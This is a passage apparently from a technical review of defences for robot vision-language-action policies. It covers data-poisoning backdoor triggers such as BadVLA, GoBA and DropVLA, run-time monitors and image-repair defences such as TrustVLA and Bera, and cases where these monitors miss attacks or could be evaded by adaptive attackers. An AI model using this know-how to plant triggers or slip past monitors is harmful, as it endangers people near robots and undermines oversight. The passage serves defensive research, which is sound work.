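Planted triggers raise a more basic problem for invariance training, which rejects cues whose relation to the action varies between environments. A trigger can have the same relation to the action in all of them. Let S be everything in the scene that the expert uses, and let T be 1 when the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise. In the poisoned data, the recorded action A is the expert's action a(S) when T = 0 and a bad action b when T = 1. A policy that uses both S and T can predict A perfectly with the same rule in every environment, so it satisfies the invariance condition and has the lowest possible error.

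Ignoring the trigger may even violate the condition. If a share εₑ of the examples in environment e is poisoned, regardless of the scene, the average action for a given scene is

E[A | S] = (1 − εₑ) · a(S) + εₑ · b.

Suppose a(S) is 0 and b is 1, and 1% of the data in one environment and 5% in another is poisoned. The best prediction from the scene alone is then 0.01 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second. If the trigger is also an input, the best prediction is 0 when the trigger is absent and 1 when it is present. Invariant risk minimisation would favour keeping the trigger because this rule is the same in both environments.

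This is because the method looks for the causes of the recorded action. The dashboard light is an effect of braking, but the attacker has made the trigger a real cause of the actions in the data. Recognising the trigger as a bad reason to act requires a judgement from outside the data. Park and colleagues similarly note that behavioural cloning will imitate bad actions if the demonstrations contain them.

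The other methods have similar problems. OREO hides the trigger in about half of the poisoned examples, but the trigger remains visible alongside the bad action in the other half. Causal-ACT selects a mask by reward, and in trial runs without the trigger, excluding the trigger's features does not raise the reward. Scrubbing removes cues that reveal which task the robot should do. The red mug in *BadVLA* made the arm fail at nearly every task, so it carried little information about the task and scrubbing would do little to remove it.

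Trusted data can answer the objection, but as with retraining, the data must include the trigger, because the invariance condition compares only situations that occur in more than one environment. If a few demonstrations in a trusted environment pair a red mug with the correct action, the mug appears with different actions in different environments, and the penalty discourages the policy from using it. A small trusted set could count as much as a large poisoned one, because the method averages the error within each environment before summing across environments. Varied kitchen scenes might well include a red mug by chance, but they are very unlikely to include a particular block of pixels.

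Human attention offers another defense because it provides information that does not come from the recorded actions. An expert moving a bowl may hardly look at a mug on the other side of the table, and a teacher using Dai and colleagues' method would not name it. The method's first training stage would then black out the mug, so the policy could not associate it with the bad action. GABRIL gives weaker protection because its penalty competes with the pressure to reproduce the poisoned actions, and the Atari results show that some reliance on a cue can remain. Neither method works if the attacker also supplies the gaze recordings or the descriptions.

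Gong and colleagues get labels by showing a vision-language model the recorded action and asking which objects matter for it. This assumes that the action had a good reason. If the arm suddenly moves the wrong way when a red mug appears, the model might reasonably select the mug. Asking which objects matter for the task, without showing the action, would avoid this problem but might make the selection less precise.

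These replies are untested, because none of the studies tried its method against a planted trigger. They also apply only if the developer controls the training. Someone who downloaded a backdoored model would have to retrain it with one of these methods, and that might not remove the backdoor.

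## Removing suspicious image regions while the robot acts

Someone who can't retrain a downloaded policy can still edit the images that reach it. For example, software could paint over the red mug that makes a robot arm fail. The backdoor would remain in the policy, but the trigger would never reach it. The software has to find and remove the trigger before the robot needs its next action.

### Erasing and repainting

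*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) developed this approach for image classifiers. In one example, a classifier normally recognises stop signs but labels them as speed limits when they carry a flower sticker. Such a trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so it tends to stand out in a map of the regions that led to the answer. Februus draws this map with a standard tool, GradCAM, and covers the most influential area with a plain box. An image generator then fills in the box to match its surroundings, and the classifier receives the repaired picture. The box has to be filled in because leaving it in place lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

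In four tests with everyday objects, traffic signs and faces, Februus lowered the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label from 100% to at most 0.25%. Because Februus edits every picture, with or without a trigger, it also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, by at most 1.7 percentage points. A trigger that worked only on certain people's faces still succeeded 15.2% of the time. When a sticky note covered a quarter of a traffic sign, the attack nearly always failed, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because the generator had to reconstruct so much of the sign.

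The most influential part of a clean image is often the object itself, and a robot arm probably needs a more accurate repair of it than a classifier does. A classifier may still recognise a bowl whose rim is slightly wrong, but an arm may fail to grasp it.

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, try to alter only the image regions that are irrelevant to the task but affect the robot's planned movement. Their method, BYOVLA, shows the opening camera image to GPT-4o, which lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task. Other software then locates them. BYOVLA blurs each irrelevant object in turn and measures how far the planned movement changes. If the change is at least 2 millimetres, it paints over the object. For backgrounds, it uses random noise instead of blur and recolours the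 region if the change is at least 1 millimetre.

This method applies the counterfactual check directly to actions. Hancock and colleagues compare two actions only by the change in the gripper's position, ignoring its rotation and opening, which mattered little in their tasks. They tested two policies, and for Octo, the one that uses diffusion, they average over five samples.

On a real arm, five irrelevant objects lowered Octo's success at putting a carrot on a plate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to the normal rate of 67%. Painting over every irrelevant object, whether or not it affected the plan, did not restore that rate. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo had trained on cluttered scenes, so a table full of imperfect repairs differed more from its training data than the clutter did. With OpenVLA, both methods raised success by 20% to 25%, but neither restored it fully, probably in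 part because GPT-4o often missed some pan lids.

BYOVLA takes about two seconds to test and edit an image, not counting the call to GPT-4o. The team therefore usually ran the test once, at the start of each attempt, in scenes where only the robot moved. An object placed on the table later would go untested.

The team did not test BYOVLA on backdoors. It might well remove a trigger such as a red mug, since GPT-4o would probably list the mug as irrelevant. But GPT-4o might not list a block of pixels, and blurring might not disable the trigger. The BadVLA attack still worked after heavy compression and noise, so a trigger could also survive blurring. The planned action would then be just as bad as before, and the trigger would appear harmless because blurring it changed nothing.

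### Looking for unusual patches

A VLA divides each image into small patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. The tokens pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the others.

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined attention weights in backdoored policies. Attention in the early layers was much the same with and without the trigger, but in the deeper layers it shifted from the object the robot was supposed to handle to the trigger. The paper's defence, Bera, looks for patches that are unusual and also attract a lot of attention in the deeper layers.

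To decide what is unusual, Bera uses clean, successful runs to calculate the average token, μ, and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers in a token normally vary together. It flags a token b if

(b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

is above a threshold. This is a squared distance from the average that gives more weight to deviations rarely found in clean images. Bera also sorts the patches into six groups by the attention they receive and flags the group with the most. It masks the patches that both tests flag, and a second network, trained to fill in missing parts of images, reconstructs them. The policy then acts on the reconstructed image.

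Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots, using a checkerboard trigger that covered 10% of the view. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered runs in which the robot carried out the attacker's unsafe action, such as hitting a teddy bear. The table shows results for the DexGraspVLA policy, with 30 runs per condition.

| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Bera | Task success with Bera, trigger present | Task success with Bera, no trigger |
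|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a can | 96.7% | 3.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Lift a cube | 90.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Pull out a tissue | 93.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Shake hands | 93.3% | 6.7% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

On OpenVLA, Bera reduced the attack success rate from at least 90% to between 3.3% and 6.7%. Without a trigger, it reduced either policy's successes by at most one in 30. But preventing the unsafe action did not always restore the right one. The rates in the table suggest that in 13% to 20% of triggered runs, the robot neither carried out the attack nor completed its task.

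Bera's two tests for suspicious patches and its reconstruction step all improved its score, which combines clean success and resistance to the attack. The full method averaged 87.5 out of 100. The average fell to 57.5 without the test for unusual tokens, 78.8 without the attention test, and 68.3 when Bera blanked the patches instead of reconstructing them. Bera restored the right action in 74.2% of triggered runs, compared with 34.2% for DeDe, an earlier method that masks patches at random and reconstructs them.

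Bera did less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. Li and colleagues conclude that such triggers are harder to detect. Bera also removes patches because they look suspicious, without checking whether removing them changes the robot's actions, so it could paint over a harmless object that is unusual and attracts attention.

### Testing a region before removing it

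Three of the same researchers helped to develop *TrustVLA*, which adds a check of this kind. Each time the policy is about to choose an action, the defence works as follows:

1. It calculates an anomaly score from the policy's internal activity. If the score is within the range found in clean runs, the policy acts on the original image.
2. If the score is too high, it uses attention to propose small regions that might contain a trigger.
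3. It masks each proposed region separately and recalculates the score.
4. It rejects every region whose removal does not bring the score back into the clean range. Among the rest, it looks for one that lowers the score a lot for its size.
5. It fills in the chosen region with plausible background and gives the policy the edited image. If no region passed step 4, it signals that the robot should stop.

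The score comes from a measure of how uncertain the model is at each patch and layer. The defence uses the model's own output stage to convert each token into scores for the V entries in its vocabulary. It takes the exponential of each score and adds them up to get a total, E, which it treats as the amount of evidence. The uncertainty is then

u = V / (E + 2V).

In clean images, u varied from patch to patch. With a trigger in view, it became low and nearly uniform. *TrustVLA* attributes this to the trigger adding the same strong signal to many patches at once, which masks the differences between them. Suppose V is 100 and two patches have evidence of 100 and 300, giving uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence at both patches by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

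The anomaly score, R, rises when uncertainty is low, evidence is high, or uncertainty varies unusually widely in the first layer. The threshold, τ, is a high value among scores from clean runs only, plus a margin.

To propose regions, the defence divides the attention that each patch receives in the late layers by its average over all layers. A high ratio means that the patch became important late, as the trigger did in Bera's tests. A region can contain at most 16 of the image's 256 patches, which keeps the search far smaller than a test of every combination. If X is the image and M_S(X) is the same image with region S masked, the test in step 4 is

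R(M_S(X)) ≤ τ.

The defence checks whether masking a region returns the internal score to normal. Unlike BYOVLA, it never compares the robot's planned action with and without the region. This helps distinguish a trigger from an object that the task requires. Masking a bowl will change the action of any policy that is trying to pick it up, but it should not make an abnormal score normal again. The defence judges the score against clean runs, a standard that comparing actions alone does not provide.

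The weakness is that the region responsible for the abnormal score may not be the one that makes the arm fail. The team acknowledges that a region counts as a cause only relative to the score they chose. The success rates are the evidence that removing the region also corrects the robot's behaviour.

### How much success the robot recovers

The *TrustVLA* team defines attack success as the share of normal task success that the robot loses when the trigger is present:

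max(0, (c − s)/c) × 100%.

Here c and s are the defended policy's success rates without and with the trigger. If they are 98% and 49%, the attack success rate is 50%. This measure isn't comparable with Bera's rate, which counts unsafe actions. The success rates themselves also matter, because a poor defence can look good on this measure. A robot that succeeds only 40% of the time in both conditions has an attack success rate of 0%.

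The team tested two attacks on OpenVLA, BadVLA and INFUSE, with 500 runs for each set of LIBERO tasks under each condition. INFUSE is a 2026 attack whose backdoor persists after the user trains the model further on clean data. Without a defence, every triggered run failed.

| LIBERO tasks | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | BadVLA, success lost | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE, success lost |
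|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% | 92.4% | 86.6% | 6.3% |

On average, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and to 2.2% for INFUSE. Compressing the image or adding noise had no effect on either attack. Resetting the parts of the model that had changed most from a clean copy left the success rate at 99.9% for BadVLA and 60.1% for INFUSE. The defence worked about as well when the BadVLA trigger's appearance, size or position changed, with a success rate of at most about 9% for the attack.

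The monitor detected all 2,000 INFUSE runs and 1,989 of the 2,000 BadVLA runs. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack, or in 40 runs with a harmless white or grey patch in the image. The lack of false alarms may depend on having enough clean examples for calibration. In a separate test on individual recordings of internal activity, the false-alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40.

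Most remaining failures under BadVLA seem to come from choosing the wrong region or boundary. When the team gave the software the trigger's true position, average success with the trigger present rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, close to the rate without a trigger.

The defence restored less performance on π0.5, a newer policy that generates its movements differently. The team reused the monitor and the region search with few changes and calls this a feasibility check. On the four sets of tasks, in the table's order, the attack success rate fell from over 99% to 0.44%, 6.04%, 11.80% and 24.06%. On the last set, the robot succeeded 60.6% of the time with the trigger and the defence, compared with 79.8% without the trigger.

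The team also ran a backdoored π0.5 on a real arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger.

| Policy and condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Blocks onto a plate and stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered policy, no trigger | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 17 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger and defence | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

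The defence recovered most of the successes lost to the trigger, but it could not recover the nine that the policy had already lost on the strawberry task through poisoned training. With 30 runs per condition, the difference between 15 and 17 successes could easily be due to chance.

### What the score test adds, and what it costs

To test whether attention alone could locate the trigger, *TrustVLA* compared several ways of choosing the region. The table shows success with the BadVLA trigger present, over 200 runs for each set of tasks.

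| Rule for choosing the region | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 81.0% | 86.0% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| Largest drop in score | 98.0% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 48.0% |
| Final rule | 98.0% | 98.0% | 74.0% | 83.5% |

Attention alone averaged 74.0%, and the final rule 88.4%. Choosing the region whose removal lowered the score most did better than attention on three sets of tasks but worse on the long, cluttered ones. The final rule also considers the region's size and adds neighbouring patches whose removal has a similar effect. This greatly improved results on the long tasks but lowered success on Goal, where the monitor also missed eight of the 200 triggered runs. Evidently, the same rule can capture the whole trigger in one scene and remove too much in another.

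In runs without a trigger, the monitor added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds to a policy call that took a little over 100. In triggered runs, it added an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds. The region search ran in only 3% to 8% of those calls, so some delays were much longer than the average. If monitoring takes equally long with and without a trigger, each search and repair took about 0.4 seconds, or nearly four policy calls. That is much faster than BYOVLA, but the delay could still be a problem while the arm is moving.

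In 50 triggered LIBERO-10 runs, the monitor detected every trigger, but the robot still failed five times. All five failures came from two tasks: placing a mug and a pudding beside a plate, and putting a book into a compartment. In both, the robot depends on details near the objects it is handling, and painting over part of the scene can erase those details. Other failures occur when the monitor misses the trigger or the search selects the wrong region.

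### Attacks that look normal inside the model

BadVLA and INFUSE both make the robot fail at its task and produce the low, uniform uncertainty that the monitor looks for. *TMT* (2026), by another team, tests the monitor on attacks with different effects. GoBA uses a physical object to redirect the robot to a goal the attacker chose. DropVLA makes the gripper open when a red dot appears in the image and the instruction contains a particular word.

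The team calibrated the monitor on clean runs from three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on other tasks. The team then repeated the test with clean runs from all the tasks.

| Attack | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.2% |
| GoBA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 21.9% |

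These results confirm the monitor's success against BadVLA but suggest that this success doesn't extend to other kinds of backdoor. Unfamiliar tasks explain some of the false alarms on GoBA, but the monitor missed most of the attacks on familiar tasks too. It caught none of the GoBA runs on a real arm. *TMT* suggests that GoBA is hard for detectors of abnormal behaviour to catch because the robot still acts coherently. Reaching for an object and closing the gripper are ordinary movements, even when the object is the wrong one.

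The comparison is limited because the team was evaluating its own rival detector, which caught 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of the three attacks on new tasks. The team also tested only the monitor, not the region search. But the search starts only after the monitor raises an alarm, so any trigger the monitor misses would stay in the image.

If a detector catches a trigger, the recorded images could also be used to retrain the policy. *TMT* retrained the three backdoored policies on matching images with and without the trigger, using the action each policy had chosen without the trigger as the correct answer for both images in a pair. Success with the trigger present rose from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while success without it changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. This supports retraining policies to act correctly with the trigger in view, as *Neural Cleanse* did for classifiers.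 However, *TMT* used known triggers and did not test whether images caught by a detector would be good enough.

### Triggers that region removal misses

Region removal assumes that the trigger occupies a small part of the image and that the robot can do without that part. The first assumption fails when a trigger changes the whole scene. For example, *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that faint reflections in a camera image could make driving models give longer, slower answers. If a cue is spread over most of the image, masking 16 patches is unlikely to bring the anomaly score back to normal. Redundant triggers in separate parts of the image cause the same problem.

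In these cases, *TrustVLA* recommends stopping the robot instead of trying to repair the image. Stopping is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but Doan and colleagues point out that a self-driving car often has to act on the image it has. Stopping may also prevent damage, but an attacker who only wants the task to fail still succeeds.

The second assumption fails when the trigger is part of an object that the task requires. If the arm misbehaves when the bowl it has to move is a certain colour, painting over the bowl in the image removes the trigger but also hides the object the arm has to move. Recolouring the bowl might work, but the software would first have to identify the colour as the trigger.

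Because this kind of monitor is calibrated on clean runs, it is also poorly suited to detecting accidental cues. A brake light on the dashboard appears throughout ordinary driving, so a policy that depends on it would get a normal score when the light was on. BYOVLA is better suited to finding such a cue because it looks for irrelevant objects that change the action, however common they are.

An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, could try to keep the policy's internal activity looking normal. *TrustVLA* tests this on a small scale, with two backdoored models on the Spatial tasks. The monitor detected all 50 triggered runs for each model, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 6.3% for one and zero for the other. These results are weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker because they cover only two models on the easiest set of tasks. The paper explicitly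 excludes adaptive attackers from its robustness claim.

Other triggers lie partly or wholly outside the image. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined graffiti in a street scene with a change in the language of the question. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) and the attack study *State Backdoor* (2026) also describe backdoors that depend on non-visual conditions, such as the robot's own state. Editing the image can't remove such conditions. Painting over the visual cue should stop a backdoor that needs both that cue and a particular word, as in DropVLA, but the monitor rarely raised the alarm that would start the search.

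## Comparing a policy's actions with and without the instruction

Another counterfactual check removes the written instruction but keeps the camera image the same. If a robot arm moves the same way with and without an instruction, the scene alone determines what it does. This is a fault when the instruction specifies a different action. A familiar object or layout may then set off the movement learned with it, much as the camera angle did for Xing and colleagues' arm.

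*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three VLAs completed LIBERO tasks without any instruction. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, is OpenVLA fine-tuned with an improved method.

| Model | Success with instruction | Success without instruction | Without instruction, Goal tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
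| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the user wants. A policy that always carried out the same task would succeed 10% of the time.

A policy given no instruction can reasonably guess the task that usually goes with the scene. The guess becomes a problem when the instruction asks for a different task. When Fang and colleagues asked for objects that had only been in the background during training, the three models touched the requested object in 39.0% of attempts and completed the task in 20.0%. Removing the familiar object raised these rates to 64.4% and 40.0%. Some of the gain may come from having one fewer object to touch by mistake. But π0.5 also grasped mostly around the familiar object when it had no instruction, which suggests that the object's presence led the model to reach for it.

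### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

To study the fault, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that can be done in LIBERO's scenes but that the models had rarely or never practised there. Some tasks target a background object or a different object, some have several steps, and some involve objects new to the models. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the requested object, whether the arm completes the task, and whether it carries out the scene's original task instead.

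Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, runs the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + w · (a_with − a_without).

With w = 1, the result is the policy's ordinary action. A larger w moves the action further in the direction the instruction already shifted it. For example, one component of the movement might be 0.8 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. If w is 1.5, the robot uses 0.8 + 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.35.

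The formula comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique for making image generators follow their prompts more closely. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had applied it to robot policies a month earlier in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They report that their version raised π0.5's success with a blank instruction from 50.1% to 70.5%, and they count this as robustness. By Fang and colleagues' reasoning, it could equally mean that the policy relies more on the scene. With a blank instruction, the two predictions should be identical, so the gain probably comes from the additional training rather than the formula.

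Fang and colleagues tried two ways to get the action without the instruction. The training-free version gives the same VLA an empty instruction. The other version trains a separate model on images alone, which avoids running the VLA on a kind of input that may not have appeared in its training. The table shows average results on LIBERO-CF.

| Model | Measure | No guidance | Training-free | Separate vision-only model |
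|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Completed requested task | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| π0.5 | Completed original task instead | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| π0 | Completed requested task | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| π0 | Completed original task instead | 45.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Completed requested task | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Completed original task instead | 78.6% | 76.3% | 41.0% |

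Guidance was much better at stopping the old behaviour than at producing the right one. With the separate model, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task about half as often as before but hardly ever completed the requested one. π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%, but finished fewer than half of those tasks.

The strength of the guidance also has to suit the model. Fang and colleagues used w = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and w = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, and found that larger values made the movements less accurate. The formula doesn't ensure that an exaggerated action is still a good way to grasp an object. Training one model for both roles by randomly leaving out instructions, a common approach in image generation, made the fault worse. On the background-object tasks, it reduced π0.5's success from 24.4% to 3.7%.

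### Results on a real arm

Fang and colleagues also tested the version with a separate vision-only model on a real arm controlled by π0.5. Each of six scenes had one familiar task, with 20 demonstrations, and two other tasks with one demonstration or none. Across all 18 tasks, with ten attempts each, guidance raised successes from 94 to 125 out of 180. Successes rose from 46 to 73 out of 120 on the 12 less familiar tasks, and from 48 to 52 out of 60 on the familiar ones.

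The arm still had trouble with three identical cups in a row. It had learned to pick up the middle cup, and when the instruction named the left or right one, it went for the middle cup in 15 of 20 attempts without guidance and 12 with it. Guidance had mixed results on tasks with several steps. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, the arm often added the banana even when the instruction mentioned only the apple. Guidance raised success on the apple-only task from two of ten attempts to seven. When the instruction reversed the order of the fruit, success fell from five attempts to four with guidance.

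A few more demonstrations helped about as much as guidance. The table gives total successes on four of the less familiar tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Demonstrations per task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, all successes came from one task, putting a cup on a plate. This fits Fang and colleagues' warning that guidance cannot create a skill the policy lacks. Guidance increased the time to compute each set of 15 actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separate model nearly doubled the memory required.

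### When the instruction is the shortcut

Exaggerating the effect of the instruction helps only if that effect is right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved objects in LIBERO scenes and found that an instruction can trigger a memorised movement. When they asked π0.5 for an object they had moved, the arm usually went to where that object had been during training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the same fault and proposes a training remedy that keeps the instruction fixed while varying the scene and the action that scene requires.

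Zhang, Li and colleagues traced the problem in π0.5 to two routes by which the instruction affects the action: one through the image, where the model locates the named object, and one directly from the instruction to the action. π0.5 reached a moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image lowered this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the object's current position, but the direct route often overrode it.

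Removing the whole instruction removes both routes, so counterfactual action guidance exaggerates both the helpful and the harmful effect. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the training-free version on a moved can of soup, the arm reached it 5 times out of 50, down from 21. In most of the other attempts, the arm closed on the butter now in the soup's old place. Guidance also lowered π0.5's success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. No such loss had appeared on the real arm with the separate vision-only model. The same team did confirm a benefit on three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, where success rose from 12.3% to 17.9%.

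Their alternative measures the two effects separately, strengthens the effect that goes through the image and subtracts the direct one. On the LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while ordinary guidance left it at 16.4%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks was 95.2%, but on the three LIBERO-CF suites it was 18.2%, only slightly better than with ordinary guidance.

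### Comparing both versions in one pass

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison into the model. It is based on π0.5, which forms an action by refining random noise in small steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, the direction and amount by which to change the unfinished action. CofactVLA computes this velocity both with the instruction and with it masked, in a single pass through the network.

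It then separates the velocity with the instruction, v_with, into a part that lies along v_without and a part at right angles to it:

v_⊥ = v_with − (⟨v_with, v_without⟩ / ‖v_without‖²) · v_without.

Angle brackets denote the dot product, and double bars denote the length of a vector. The final velocity is v_with + γ · v_⊥, with γ set to 2. For example, if v_without is (1, 0) and v_with is (0.8, 0.3), then v_⊥ is (0, 0.3) and the final velocity is (0.8, 0.9). This keeps the part that the two predictions share and triples the part that appears only with the instruction.

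Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that the projection avoids the distorted movements that plain subtraction can cause. But it also prevents some useful corrections, because it cannot strengthen an instruction whose only effect is to shorten or reverse a movement. In the earlier example with a single number, 0.5 and 0.8 lie along the same line, so v_⊥ is zero and the action stays at 0.5.

A second component finds the directions in which the model's internal features vary more without the instruction than with it, and removes 15% of the features' content along those directions. The supporting proof assumes that these directions contain only misleading visual information, which may not be true in a real network.

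CofactVLA scored 98.5% on LIBERO, compared with 97.0% for the team's own baseline and 97.5% for a version that used counterfactual action guidance. If the team ran each of the 40 tasks ten times, the one-point lead over guidance is four runs. On LIBERO-Plus, CofactVLA scored 69.1%, higher than the other models in the comparison, but the team did not include π0.5 itself. On the LIBERO-Plus scenes with altered layouts, CofactVLA scored 70.2%, while Zhang, Li and colleagues measured 85.8% for an ordinary π0.5. Differences in training and testing may explain part of the gap, but the LIBERO-Plus result is not good evidence that the method improved its base model.

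The results on a real arm are stronger. Over four tasks with 100 attempts each, CofactVLA succeeded 90.8% of the time and π0.5 71.0%. The largest difference was in picking out a red cube among other coloured blocks, where CofactVLA succeeded 88% of the time and π0.5 31%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues then changed the tablecloths and plates, added similar-looking objects and reworded some instructions. Average success was 75.8% for CofactVLA and 23.5% for π0.5. π0.5 had always succeeded in moving a tennis ball between two plates, but it failed every time in the changed scene.

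These tests mainly show that the arm can still do a practised task when the scene looks different. They don't show whether it would obey a new instruction in a familiar scene. LIBERO-CF measures this, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues report no results on it.

### Why the correction may vanish when a trigger is present

Comparing actions with and without the instruction is unlikely to work as a defence against backdoors. This is an argument from the formulas, not an experimental result. Removing a suspicious region, as *TrustVLA* does, can take the trigger out of the image. Removing the instruction leaves the trigger in view both times. If the trigger makes the policy take a bad action b whatever the instruction, then a_with and a_without both equal b, and

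a = b + w · (b − b) = b.

No value of w changes the result. CofactVLA's projection has the same problem, because v_⊥ is zero when the two velocities are equal. If the internal features are also identical, its second component has nothing to remove either. *TAG* (Zhou et al., 2026) compares the policy's actions with and without the target object in the image. A trigger that overrides the target object would defeat that comparison in the same way.

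Accidental shortcuts already cause a milder form of this. Zhan and colleagues observe that when the instruction has little influence, the predictions with and without it are nearly the same. The correction is therefore smallest when it is most needed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 98.2% of the LIBERO-Object tasks without an instruction, and neither version of guidance produced any successes on the corresponding LIBERO-CF tasks.

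Using a separately trained vision-only model could make the robot's action worse. If that model learned from the same poisoned data, it may also produce b, and the correction is again zero. If it learned from clean data, it may produce the normal action, and guidance then pushes the robot away from that action. With a normal action of 0.2, a bad action of 0.9 and w = 1.5, the result is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.25, which is further from normal than the attack alone. Guidance could also exaggerate the bad action in DropVLA, whose trigger includes a word in the instruction, because removing the instruction removes that word and leaves only a_with bad.

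Not every backdoor makes the policy ignore the instruction completely. BadVLA makes the robot fail without controlling how it fails, so the instruction may still have some effect on the robot's movements. The correction would then be nonzero, but there is no reason to expect it to point towards the right action.

The comparison might be more useful as an alarm. If a policy normally responds to its instructions and suddenly stops responding to them, a trigger may be present. But a familiar scene can also make a policy ignore its instructions, so the alarm could go off during ordinary work.

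Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zhang, Wu and colleagues report tests on a backdoored policy. None of the ten rival detectors in *TMT* compares actions with and without the instruction. The closest, STRIP, alters the robot's observations and checks how the policy responds. On GoBA, the attack that redirects the robot to another goal, STRIP caught 4.0% of triggered runs on new tasks. After calibration on clean runs from all the tasks, it caught 80.4%, with false alarms in 3.0% of clean runs.

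## Models that question their own plans in words

The run-time checks described so far compare a policy's actions on two versions of its input. Counterfactual VLA, the driving model by Peng and colleagues, keeps the input unchanged and examines the planned action instead. It can go through four steps before the car moves:

1. From two front-camera videos and the car's recent motion, the model writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds.
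2. It writes a short paragraph about what would happen if the car followed the plan, and what is wrong with it.
3. It writes a revised plan.
4. It outputs a trajectory to match the revised plan.

A plan is a timed sequence of phrases from a fixed list covering speed, steering and lane changes. In one example, the first plan was to accelerate for 1.8 seconds and then keep a steady speed through an intersection. The model then generated a paragraph that mentioned a pedestrian crossing and a yield sign, and the revised plan included half a second of braking.

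Steps 2 and 3 are optional. After the first plan, the model writes a word that opens either a reflection or the trajectory. It learned to choose between them by training on a mixture of examples with and without reflections. In *CAST*, by contrast, an outside model wrote the alternatives before training, and the robot never reviewed its own plans.

### Finding plans worth correcting

To get training examples, Peng and colleagues started with a model that wrote plans but did not question them. For each scene, they sampled six trajectories based on the model's plan and six based on a plan extracted from the human driver's path. They kept a scene if the best trajectory from the model's plan was more than 0.5 metres off and the human's plan gave a better one. Across the validation data, using the human's plan lowered the error from 0.8411 to 0.4831 metres.

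A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then wrote the reflections. Given the videos, the faulty plan and the human's plan, it had to explain in at most 80 words why the faulty plan was worse. Peng and colleagues instructed it to point to visible evidence and never to reveal that it had seen the human's plan. The team mixed the resulting examples, about 200,000 in all, with ordinary driving data. Training did not reward the model for reproducing the faulty first plans.

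The larger model is given the driver's action but has to infer the reason for it. If a driver waits for a van to move while a red light is also in view, the explanation may cite the light. The written reasons can therefore contain the same spurious cues as the recordings. Poisoned recordings could cause a worse problem, because the larger model would then have to justify the attacker's bad action as the plan.

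### How much the reflection adds

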